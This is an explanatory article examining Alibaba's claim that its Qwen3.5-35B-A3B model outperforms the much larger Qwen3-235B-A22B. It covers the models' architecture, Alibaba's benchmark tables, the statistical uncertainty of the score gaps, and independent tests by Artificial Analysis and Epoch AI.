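# Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the claim that it outperforms Qwen3-235B-A22B

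## What Alibaba claimed, and the models it compared

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (the 35B model) is an AI model that takes in text, images and video and writes text. The Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released it on 24 February 2026 for anyone to download. It has about 35 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, and uses about 3 billion of them at each step. Alibaba said in the announcement that the 35B model surpasses Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, two of its earlier models with almost seven times as many parameters. Alibaba credited the gain to a better architecture (the layout of the calculations inside the model), better training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

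### The announcement and its reception

The Qwen team announced the model in a post on X. Latent.Space's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Closing the Loop* (2026), a news roundup from the following day, gives the slogan as "more intelligence, less compute". The post introduced four products as a medium-sized series: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-Flash. Flash is the version of the 35B model that Alibaba hosts for paying customers. According to Qwen's model card for the 35B model, Flash adds built-in tools and accepts much longer inputs by default.

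The three downloadable models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* describes all four models as Apache-licensed, but Flash appears to be proprietary, as VentureBeat noted, and is available only through Alibaba's cloud service.

Accounts of the post agree on the comparison but differ on how strong a conclusion Alibaba drew from it. GMT8 Press (2026) carried a translation in which the result proves that "architecture, data quality, and reinforcement learning are key", rather than simply adding parameters. Latent.Space, which linked to the post itself, reported the milder claim that the three together can outperform an increase in parameters alone. The difference matters because one good small model is enough to show that better methods *can* outweigh a sevenfold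 difference in size, whereas showing that methods generally matter more than size would require training many models and varying one factor at a time.

The press mostly repeated the strong version of the claim without attributing it to Alibaba. The Decoder stated as fact that the 35B model outperforms its much larger predecessor, and called this "a clear sign" that architecture, data and reinforcement learning matter more than raw size. VentureBeat wrote that benchmark results "validate this architectural shift", next to a chart that it credited to Alibaba. It also referred to "third-party benchmark tests", which readers could mistake for independent evidence. Scores supplied by a company are still its own evidence, even if outsiders wrote the tests. The two outlets also disagreed about the results, as VentureBeat listed multilingual knowledge among the areas where the 35B model beats OpenAI's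 GPT-5 mini, while The Decoder had GPT-5 mini in the lead there. EqualOcean, a business news site, was more careful and introduced the comparison with "According to the company". None of the three reported tests of its own.

Alibaba claims less on its technical pages than in its post. On the model card, Qwen claims parity with the Qwen3 generation and a lead only over the Qwen3-VL models. On the product page *qwen3.5-35b-a3b*, Alibaba Cloud describes the model's overall performance as similar to that of Qwen3.5-27B and does not mention the older models.

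### How to read the names

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The 35B model has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it, and runs the model again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand passes through the model.

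A dense model, such as Qwen3.5-27B, uses every parameter in every pass. The 35B model is instead a mixture of experts. Each of its 40 layers has 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to eight of them. One additional shared expert processes every token. The layer combines the results and passes them to the next layer, where another router selects experts again.

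In the model's name, "35B" is the total number of parameters, 35 billion, and "A3B" is the number of active parameters, the roughly 3 billion that process any one token. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the launch post for the whole generation, gives both figures for the largest model, which has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion "per forward pass". The total determines how much memory the model needs, because the routers choose anew for each token and the computer has to keep all the experts at hand. The active parameters determine most of the arithmetic. Each is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the 35B model needs about 6 billion operations per token and a model with 22 billion active parameters needs about 44 billion, leaving aside the extra work of consulting earlier text.

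| Model | Generation | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (all versions) | Qwen3 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | text |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Qwen3 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | text, images, video |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% | text, images, video |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | 10 billion | 8.2% | text, images, video |
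| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 8.6% | text, images, video |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 100% | text, images, video |

The total arithmetic needed for an answer depends on the number of tokens as well as the arithmetic per token. Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning requires a full pass through the model. Thinking mode often improves results on mathematics, programming and other problems with several steps, so a score means little unless the reader knows whether it was on. It is on by default in the Qwen3.5 models. Interconnects AI, a newsletter whose writers tried the family for several days, called it "a clear upgrade" on the previous version but found that the small models still tend to overthink.

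Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is also an open-weights model, which means that Alibaba has published all of its parameters, also called weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it without Alibaba's permission or knowledge. Alibaba also published a base version, which is the model before post-training, the stage that follows the initial learning from text and images and includes reinforcement learning. But Alibaba has disclosed little of the training data or the method, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with the older models far more easily than they can check the explanation for it.

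Such comparisons rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU-Pro, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. Small differences in procedure, such as the wording of the instructions or how much reasoning the tester allows, can change a score. Contamination can also change it. This happens when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them, so a model can recall an answer instead of working it out.

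### The older models

Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B in April 2025 as a flagship of the Qwen3 family. It could answer with or without thinking, and users switched between the two modes with a short command in the prompt. In July the team dropped this switch and released a separate version for each mode. *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*, by the programmer Simon Willison, describes the non-thinking version, which came out on 21 July with little publicity. The thinking version followed on 25 July. When Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*, asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it reasoned for 166 seconds, longer than he had ever seen a model think, and he judged the pelican "not so great".

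The suffix 2507 stands for July 2025. Both 2507 models are the same size as the April model. Thinking-2507 natively accepts up to 262,144 tokens at once, the same as the 35B model. The April model accepts 32,768, or 131,072 with a technique that extends the limit.

Alibaba's post said the new model had beaten "Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507", which could mean either Instruct-2507 or Thinking-2507. The benchmark table on the new models' cards is even vaguer. It labels the older model's column "Qwen3-235B-A22B", with no date or variant, which taken literally is the name of the April release. The variant matters because if the 35B model thinks and is compared with Instruct-2507, part of any lead comes from the thinking, and the reader learns less about the models themselves. Thinking-2507 is the fair comparison, and it is also harder to beat on most problems that reward long reasoning.

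The other model in the comparison, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, is the same size and also reads images and video ("VL" stands for vision and language). Alibaba needed it because the text-only 235B model cannot process images. Qwen3 had separate text and vision models at this size, while Qwen3.5 combines them. Alibaba claims that one small model beats both older models, each in its own specialty. That is harder than beating either alone, provided that each was in fact tested on its specialty.

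Alibaba had already made a similar claim for a larger model in the same generation, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which it released on 16 February and said matched Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters (Alibaba, 2026). The medium series, including the 35B model, followed eight days later. Willison also lists smaller models in the family, with 9, 4, 2 and 0.8 billion parameters. Alibaba has since replaced the 35B model with others of the same size, first Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba Cloud presented as better "by a wide margin" at programming tasks, and then, in December 2026, Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

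### How large the gap in size is

The older models have 235/35 = 6.7 times as many total parameters as the 35B model and 22/3 = 7.3 times as many active parameters. The figures in the names are rounded, which matters most for the smallest one. If "3B" covers anything from 2.5 to 3.5 billion, the true ratio of active parameters is between 6.3 and 8.8. The total and active ratios are close because the old and new designs activate a similar share of their parameters, 9.4 and 8.6 per cent. "Almost seven times its size" is therefore a reasonable summary for both memory and arithmetic.

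A model with fewer total parameters than another can still have more active ones. Qwen3.5-27B has fewer total parameters than the 35B model but nine times as many active ones, so it needs less memory for its weights and far more computation for each token. Alibaba Cloud nonetheless rates the two as comparable overall, so neither parameter count alone is enough to predict how well a model will perform.

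The 35B model came out seven months after the 2507 models and about ten months after the April 2025 original. If the claim holds, Alibaba cut memory and per-token computation by a factor of about seven in well under a year without losing ability.

### Two claims in one sentence

Alibaba's sentence claims that the small model performs better and gives a cause, and the first claim could be true even if the second is wrong. "Surpasses" doesn't specify the tasks, the mode or the margin. A model can lead on most benchmarks and still trail on an ability that few of them measure. One candidate is knowledge of obscure facts, since a model has to store them in its parameters. Checking the performance claim requires scores for both models under the same conditions, preferably from people with no stake in the result and on questions that weren't in either model's training data.

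The claim about causes is much harder to test. Alibaba changed the architecture, the data and the reinforcement learning together between the two generations, so comparing the finished models cannot show how much each change contributed. Other factors may also have contributed. A developer can improve a small model by training it on more text, or by distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. If distillation played a large part here, some of the small model's ability would come from the larger model's size.

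Even if both claims are true, they don't show that size has stopped mattering, because the comparison is between a new small model and an old large one. The effect of size shows only when two models share a generation and a method. Within the Qwen3.5 generation, Alibaba's own post named the 122B and 27B models as the ones to close in on the best models in the world. Both have more active parameters than the 35B model, and the 122B model also has more total parameters. Alibaba has also kept building larger models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), its flagship Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, about six times as many as the largest open Qwen3.5 model.

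## Alibaba's own benchmark results

Alibaba supports its claim with two tables on the 35B model's card, one for language and one for images and video. The language table has 37 rows, 30 of which include a score for the 235B model. The 35B model leads in 20 of those 30. The vision table compares the 35B model with the 235B vision model in all 45 rows, and the 35B model leads in 37.

| Category | Rows with both scores | 35B model leads | Leads by 2 points or more | Trails by 2 points or more |
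|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction following | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Long texts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Science and mathematics | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Coding | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| General agent tasks | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Multilingual | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| All language rows | 30 | 20 | 14 | 3 |
| Visual science and puzzles | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| General questions on images | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
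| Documents | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Spatial | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Video | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Operating a screen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Images with tools | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Medical images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All vision rows | 45 | 37 | 29 | 2 |

Many of the language rows are close. Fewer than two points separate the models in 13 of them, and the 35B model wins six of these and loses seven. Among the other 17 it wins 14, and its three clear defeats are all in coding. (Codeforces gives a rating instead of a percentage, and the table counts the 118-point gap there as a clear defeat.)

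If each benchmark were a fair coin toss, a model would win at least 20 of 30 about once in 20 attempts, and at least 37 of 45 less than once in 100,000. Chance would produce such results more often than that in practice, because several benchmarks are versions of the same exam and so aren't independent. By win count alone, Alibaba has a strong case in vision and a rather weak one in language, where the case depends on how large some of the wins are.

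### Which older model the column describes

The older model's column in the language table doesn't name a variant, but the scores belong to Thinking-2507. Qwen listed the same scores on that model's own card, 84.4 on MMLU-Pro and 81.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and six more rows match exactly. The other variants scored differently on those two tests. The April model scored 82.8 and 71.1 in thinking mode, and Instruct-2507 scored 83.0 and 77.5, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's comparison was therefore fair, since both models were thinking models.

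Some of the older model's figures changed between the two cards. Thinking-2507 rose from 83.9 to 85.1 on the February HMMT mathematics contest, from 74.1 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, from 32.5 to 32.7 on OJBench, and from 2134 to 2146 in its Codeforces rating. Alibaba doesn't explain the changes, but a fresh run is the most likely reason. The LiveCodeBench change put the older model ahead, because the 35B model's 74.6 beats the old figure but not the new one. On MMLU-ProX, the older model fell from 81.0 to 77.9, perhaps because the new figure averages a different set of languages. The 35B model scored 81.0, so it would have tied with the July figure.

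The vision column also consists mostly of a thinking model's scores. Nearly all its figures that also appear in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* are those of Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking. Two rows, ScreenSpot Pro and AndroidWorld, use scores from the non-thinking Instruct version, which did slightly better on them. But Alibaba didn't use the higher score in every row. Instruct scored 92.0 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, where the 35B model scored 91.0. On V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures, Instruct scored 93.7 with tools and the 35B model scored 92.7. If the column used the better published score for each row, the 35B model would lead in 35 rows instead of 37.

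### The language rows

| Test | What it asks of the model | 235B | 35B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions with up to ten options | 84.4 | 85.3 | +0.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | A corrected edition of an older academic exam | 93.8 | 93.3 | −0.5 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 92.1 | 90.2 | −1.9 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions across many fields | 64.9 | 63.4 | −1.5 |
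| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 87.8 | 91.9 | +4.1 |
| IFBench | Less familiar instructions of the same kind | 51.7 | 70.2 | +18.5 |
| MultiChallenge | Conversations in which earlier requests still apply | 50.2 | 60.0 | +9.8 |
| AA-LCR | Questions that draw on several long documents | 60.0 | 58.5 | −1.5 |
| LongBench v2 | Multiple-choice questions on long texts | 54.8 | 59.0 | +4.2 |
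| HLE | Very hard questions from specialists | 18.2 | 22.4 | +4.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics | 81.1 | 84.2 | +3.1 |
| HMMT Feb 2025 | A student mathematics contest | 85.1 | 89.0 | +3.9 |
| HMMT Nov 2025 | The same organisers' November contest | 89.5 | 89.2 | −0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Recent problems from programming contests | 75.1 | 74.6 | −0.5 |
| Codeforces | Contest problems, with a rating as the score | 2146 | 2028 | −118 |
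| OJBench | Harder contest problems | 32.7 | 36.0 | +3.3 |
| FullStackBench, English | Programming tasks from many kinds of software | 61.1 | 58.1 | −3.0 |
| FullStackBench, Chinese | The same kind of task in Chinese | 63.1 | 55.0 | −8.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Correct calls to outside tools | 54.8 | 67.3 | +12.5 |
| TAU2-Bench | Customer service under a company's rules | 58.5 | 81.2 | +22.7 |
| VITA-Bench | Errands such as ordering food or booking travel | 31.6 | 31.9 | +0.3 |
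| DeepPlanning | Long plans under many constraints | 17.1 | 22.8 | +5.7 |
| MMMLU | An academic exam in 14 languages | 83.4 | 85.2 | +1.8 |
| MMLU-ProX | MMLU-Pro in 29 languages | 77.9 | 81.0 | +3.1 |
| NOVA-63 | Exam questions in several languages | 55.4 | 57.1 | +1.7 |
| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 81.0 | 79.7 | −1.3 |
| Global PIQA | Physical common sense in many languages | 85.7 | 86.6 | +0.9 |
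| PolyMATH | Mathematics in 18 languages | 60.1 | 64.4 | +4.3 |
| WMT24++ | Translation across 55 languages | 75.8 | 76.3 | +0.5 |
| MAXIFE | Instruction following in many languages | 83.2 | 86.6 | +3.4 |

The largest gain is on TAU2-Bench, where the model acts as a service agent for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. It must use the company's systems to help a simulated customer while following the company's rules. The 35B model scored 81.2, compared with 58.5 for the 235B model. It also scored slightly higher than the 122B model (79.5) and the 27B model (79.0), which both use more parameters per token.

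In that row, Alibaba seems to have reused an old, uncorrected result for Thinking-2507. Qwen states in a footnote that all models were tested with the corrections to the airline tasks that Anthropic proposed in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. But Thinking-2507's scores from July 2025, which were 71.9 for retail, 58.0 for airline and 45.6 for telecom, average exactly 58.5. Even a perfect airline score would raise that average only to 72.5, so the missing corrections can't explain the whole gap.

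The next largest gains are on IFBench and BFCL-V4. The older model scored 87.8 on IFEval, the better-known test of checkable instructions, but only 51.7 on IFBench. The 35B model scored 91.9 on IFEval and 70.2 on IFBench, so it copes better with unfamiliar kinds of instructions. Agent tasks and instruction following together account for seven of the 35B model's 20 wins and for its four largest margins. Alibaba put much of its reinforcement learning into agent tasks, which may explain these gains.

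The 35B model scores lower than Qwen3-235B-A22B in three of the four knowledge rows, and the only multilingual row where it trails is INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge. None of these gaps exceeds two points, but they are consistent with a smaller model having less room to store facts. The 35B model also trails in four of the five coding rows. Its largest deficit in the language table is 8.1 points, on the Chinese half of FullStackBench. The 122B model trails Qwen3-235B-A22B there too, so Alibaba's newer methods didn't make up the difference on this test even with more than three times the 35B model's parameters.

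The 235B model has no score for two better-known coding tests that might have changed that result. The 35B model scored 69.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real bugs in existing software, and 40.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests doing jobs on a computer's command line. The 235B model also has no scores in the five rows for web search. In a footnote, Qwen says only that blank cells mean "scores not yet available or not applicable". These seven tests are the closest to the agent work for which Alibaba promotes the new models. The older model's weak results on the other agent tasks suggest that it would have lost most of these seven, but the card has no evidence of that. If the 235B model had scores for all seven, the 35B model's total could be anything from 20 to 27 out of 37.

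The improvement between generations was large enough to offset a sevenfold cut in parameters on most tests, but size still makes a difference within a generation. In the same table, the 122B model, which is from the same generation as the 35B model, leads it in 36 of the 37 language rows, all except TAU2-Bench. The 122B model also beats Thinking-2507 in 27 of the 30 rows where both have scores, including seven of the ten where the 35B model lost to Thinking-2507.

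### The vision rows

The 35B model's lead over the 235B vision model is wider and more consistent. It scored higher in all nine rows for science and puzzles. On VlmsAreBlind, a test of simple questions about shapes, such as whether two lines cross, it scored 97.0 against 79.5. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, it scored 83.9 against 74.6. But its lead was only 0.8 points on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with figures, and 0.4 on MathVista, another mathematics test.

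The 35B model scored 14 to 24 points higher than the older model on the three medical tests. On SLAKE, which consists of questions about medical scans, it scored 78.7 against 54.7. The older model was weak there, since OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 70.5. On CharXiv, a test of reasoning about charts from scientific papers, the 35B model scored 77.5 against 66.1. It also gained 12 points on each of two tests about physical surroundings, LingoQA (questions about driving scenes) and ERQA (questions a robot would need to answer). In video, its largest gain was 7.8 points on LVBench, which uses very long recordings, and its only loss was 0.4 points on MVBench, which uses short clips.

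OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer from screenshots by clicking and typing. The 35B model scored 54.5 and the older 235B vision model scored 38.1. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists the same 38.1 under the name OSWorld, so Alibaba probably reused that figure too. In that report, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a far smaller model from the same generation, scored 41.0, so size wasn't helping much on this test. The 35B model's 16-point lead is a real gain over the previous generation, but the 235B vision model wasn't that generation's strongest model here.

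Finding objects is the main weakness. Five of the eight vision rows that the 35B model loses are spatial:

- RefCOCO asks the model to find the object that a phrase describes (89.2 against 91.1).
- ODinW-13 asks it to find every object of given kinds in varied pictures (42.6 against 43.2).
- EmbSpatialBench asks how objects are placed relative to one another (83.1 against 84.3).
- RefSpatialBench asks it to point to a place described in words (63.5 against 69.9).
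- SUN RGB-D asks for three-dimensional boxes around objects in a room (33.4 against 34.9).

The shortfall is larger against the older Instruct version, which scored 48.6 on ODinW-13 and 39.4 on SUN RGB-D, six points above the 35B model on each. The 35B model leads by 2.1 points on Hypersim and 0.7 on nuScenes, which also involve objects in three dimensions. Its other clear loss in vision is on SimpleVQA, where it scored 58.3 against 61.3. That test consists of short factual questions about pictures, so the loss fits the pattern in the knowledge rows.

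### How much of a gap could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and another equally good sample would give a somewhat different score. The difference tends to be larger for a small benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, whose full set has 198 questions according to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score, or the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 35B model that is √(0.842 × 0.158 / 198), or 2.6 percentage points. For Thinking-2507 it is 2.8.

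The gap between two scores is less certain than either score. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Here that is √(2.6² + 2.8²), or about 3.8 points, which is larger than the 3.1-point gap. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, runs from about −4 to +11 points, so a single run of each model would not settle which model is better.

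Alibaba probably ran GPQA Diamond more than once on each model. The test has 198 questions, and 166 right answers make 83.8 per cent while 167 make 84.3, so a single full run can't produce Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score of 84.2. A single run can't produce the older model's 81.1 either. Both figures are almost certainly averages. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba put every GPQA Diamond question to the original Qwen3 models ten times and averaged the results. The model card for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B doesn't give the number of runs.

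Averaging repeated runs removes only part of the uncertainty. It reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but the uncertainty from the choice of questions remains because every run uses the same 198. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across questions, one third of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the questions and two thirds from the randomness in the answers. With *K* runs, the variance falls to (1 + 2/*K*)/3 of its original size. Ten runs would leave 40 per cent of it and reduce the standard error from 3.8 points to about 2.4. The split for GPQA Diamond won't be exactly the same, but if it were, a 3.1-point gap would still be within the range of chance.

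Paired comparison addresses the other part. Both models answered the same questions, and models tend to miss the same ones, so a difficult set lowers both scores. Subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question before measuring the spread removes much of that shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb for many tests, that the standard error of the paired difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of one model's score. For GPQA Diamond, that would be about 2.7 points with one run each.

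For models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the smallest significant gap is 11 points with one unpaired run, 8 with either pairing or averaging, and between 2 and 4 with both. GPQA Diamond is about the same size, so its 3.1-point gap may be real but is close to the limit of what the test can detect. Alibaba would have to publish question-by-question results to settle this, but the model card gives only averages.

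The same caution applies to other rows, to different degrees. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a gap of 0.9 points is stronger evidence of a real difference there than it would be on GPQA Diamond. One HMMT contest has only about 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. Even if the models were equally good, 75 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about four "significant" differences by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for this. A correction would make little difference to the 23-point lead on TAU2-Bench, but it would leave little evidence of a real difference for most of the gaps under two points.

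*evalci* (2026) points out that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Alibaba's own figures show shifts of that size. In February, it gave the 35B model 69.2 on SWE-bench Verified and the 27B model 72.4. In a later table for Qwen3.6, Alibaba Cloud gave the same two models 70.0 and 75.0. The 27B model's score rose 2.6 points with no announced change to the model. The increase could be due to chance or different test settings.

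### The choice of tests and settings

Alibaba chose which tests to include, and the new table omits three tests of writing and general preference that were on the July card for Thinking-2507 (Arena-Hard v2, Creative Writing v3 and WritingBench). The table therefore can't show whether the 35B model writes as well as the older one. However, the choice of tests doesn't seem to explain the 35B model's wins. The model wins nine of the 14 tests that were already on the July card and 11 of the 16 new ones, nearly the same proportion.

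Newer tests can still favour a newer model, because its developers may have seen the test or trained the model on similar tasks, which the older model's developers could not have done. BFCL-V4, for example, replaced BFCL-V3, the version on the July card, where Thinking-2507 scored 71.9. The November HMMT contest took place after Thinking-2507 came out and before the 35B model did, so only the 35B model could have been trained on its problems (contamination). Thinking-2507 leads by 0.3 points on that contest but trails by 3.9 on the February one. The contest has too few problems for this to be strong evidence, but the scores show no sign that the 35B model benefited from contamination.

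The two models may also have been tested with different settings. Qwen recommends a temperature (how random the word choice is) of 0.6 for Thinking-2507 and 1.0 for most of the 35B model's work. Each model may do best at its own temperature, but any figures copied from an old model card were also produced with the old prompts and length limits. On HLE, Thinking-2507 answered only the text questions because it can't read images. The 35B model can read images, and the new card doesn't say whether it answered the full exam, so the two scores, which are 4.2 points apart, may come from different sets of questions.

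Alibaba's test conditions favoured its new models in some vision rows and their rivals in another. For BabyVision, TIR-Bench and V\*, it printed two scores for the new models, "with CI" and "without CI". CI probably stands for code interpreter, a tool that lets the model run short programs, for instance to enlarge part of a picture. On TIR-Bench the 35B model scored 55.5 with CI and 38.0 without, while the older vision model has a single score of 29.8. If the older model worked without tools, as it did on V\*, the score without CI is the fairer comparison. The 35B model still wins all three rows without CI. MathVision favoured the rivals, because Alibaba used one fixed prompt for its new models but took the better of two runs with different prompts for the others. The 35B model still won by nine points.

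The results in which the new model loses are the easiest to believe, because a company has little reason to invent them. One is the Codeforces result, where the 35B model's rating is 118 points below the older model's. By the usual formula for such ratings, it would win about one contest in three against the older model. Alibaba used its own set of problems for this test, which makes the result hard for outsiders to repeat. Most of the other tests are public, so outsiders can run both models on them under the same conditions.

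## Tests by outside evaluators

The testing company Artificial Analysis and the research institute Epoch AI have each tested the 35B model and Thinking-2507. On tests that Alibaba also ran, their results are close to Alibaba's. Each also combines many tests into one index, and the two indexes use unrelated scales. On Artificial Analysis's index, the 35B model led Thinking-2507 by 37.1 to 29.5 in April 2026. On Epoch's, the two are almost level, with the 35B model at 144 and Thinking-2507 at 143. The indexes disagree mostly because Artificial Analysis's gives more weight to agent work and instruction following, where the 35B model is much better. The two models are about equal at most other things.

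### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, scores the answers by fixed rules and combines the scores into an index by weighted average, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 4.0 of the index, in use from January to June 2026, had ten tests in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning. The news site Dataconomy republished the results for seven of the tests in *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* and *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 (Reasoning)*, both updated on 10 April 2026. It also has a page from two weeks earlier for the 35B model with thinking switched off, *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)*.

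| Test | What the model has to do | Thinking-2507 | 35B | 35B without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Fix a phone customer's problem in conversation | 53.2 | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| IFBench | Follow unfamiliar instructions exactly | 51.2 | 72.5 | 44.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Do jobs on a computer's command line | 13.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 79.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 |
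| HLE | Answer very hard questions from specialists | 15.0 | 19.7 | 12.8 |
| AA-LCR | Answer questions that draw on several long documents | 67.0 | 62.7 | 55.3 |
| SciCode | Write programs for scientific problems | 42.4 | 37.7 | 29.3 |
| Index, version 4.0 | | 29.5 | 37.1 | 30.7 |

Dataconomy's copies have some misplaced decimal points (GPQA Diamond appears as "845%"), but the index score for Thinking-2507 agrees with the 29 given in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026). Dataconomy's copy is the only source for the 35B model's score of 37.1.

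Artificial Analysis's results support Alibaba's table on the benchmarks they share. On GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis measured a gap of 5.5 points and Alibaba 3.1. On HLE, Artificial Analysis scored both models about three points lower than Alibaba did, so the gap is almost the same. Their IFBench scores differ by no more than about two points for either model. Thinking-2507 leads on AA-LCR in both sets of results.

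The customer-service result matters most, because Alibaba's own comparison on that test probably used an old, uncorrected score for Thinking-2507. Artificial Analysis ran both models on the telecom part, which has 114 tasks, and tried each task three times. In a typical task, a simulated customer's mobile data has stopped working. Instruct-2507, the non-thinking counterpart of Thinking-2507, plays the customer for every model. The model being tested can look things up and change settings in the company's systems, but only the customer can operate the phone, so the model must also talk the customer through some steps. It succeeds only if the phone works at the end. The 35B model's score is equivalent to 305 successes in 342 attempts (89%), and Thinking-2507's to 182 (53%). Even if repeating the tasks added no information, the standard error of the gap would be about 5.5 points, so a 36-point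 gap is too large to be chance.

The lead in terminal work is less certain. Terminal-Bench Hard has only 44 tasks, again with three attempts each, and the scores correspond to 35 and 18 successes out of 132. The standard error of the 12.9-point gap is about 8 points if the repeated attempts add no precision, and about 6 if they help as much as in Miller's worked example, so the gap is close to the limit of what chance could produce. The result still adds useful information, because Alibaba's table had no score for the 235B model on command-line work.

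The 35B model scores 4.7 points lower than the 235B model on SciCode. This is consistent with Alibaba's own coding results, where it scored lower on four out of five tests. It seems to be better than the older model at using tools to work through a task, and slightly worse at writing a difficult program from a description.

### How much one test contributes

τ²-Bench Telecom accounts for a large part of the 7.6-point index gap. It shared the agents category with GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations and an AI judge compares their work. If τ²-Bench made up between a third and a half of the category, the 36-point lead on it added 3 to 4.5 points to the index. Coding added another 1.8 points. On the four tests in the table that involve neither agent work nor instruction following (GPQA Diamond, HLE, AA-LCR and SciCode), the 35B model wins two and loses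 two, and its average lead is 0.3 points.

With thinking off, the 35B model still has a higher index score than Thinking-2507, 30.7 to 29.5, although it scores lower on five of the seven tests. It leads by three points on GPQA Diamond and by 33 on τ²-Bench Telecom. If it had only matched Thinking-2507 on τ²-Bench Telecom, its index score would be 28 or lower, below Thinking-2507's.

The 35B model's lead on the index reflects a real advantage in customer service under a company's rules, and it is by far the better choice of the two for that work. But the index is a poor guide to how the models compare on other tasks.

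The timing also helped the newer model. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article about version 4.0 on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists three tests that Artificial Analysis removed because the best models had nearly mastered them: MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the mathematics contest AIME 2025. Thinking-2507 had done well on all three, scoring 84.3, 78.8 and 91.0 respectively, and in Alibaba's table the two models are within a point of each other on the first two. With those tests included, the index would probably have shown a smaller gap.

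Some of the lead may also come from longer reasoning. The 35B model generated about 100 million tokens during the April tests, while Thinking-2507 generated about 63 million.

### Later versions of the index

Artificial Analysis changes its index often, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. In June 2026 it dropped IFBench because the test no longer separated the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also replaced τ²-Bench Telecom with a harder set of banking tasks, and Terminal-Bench Hard with Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 35B model had its largest leads over Thinking-2507 on the three tests that were removed.

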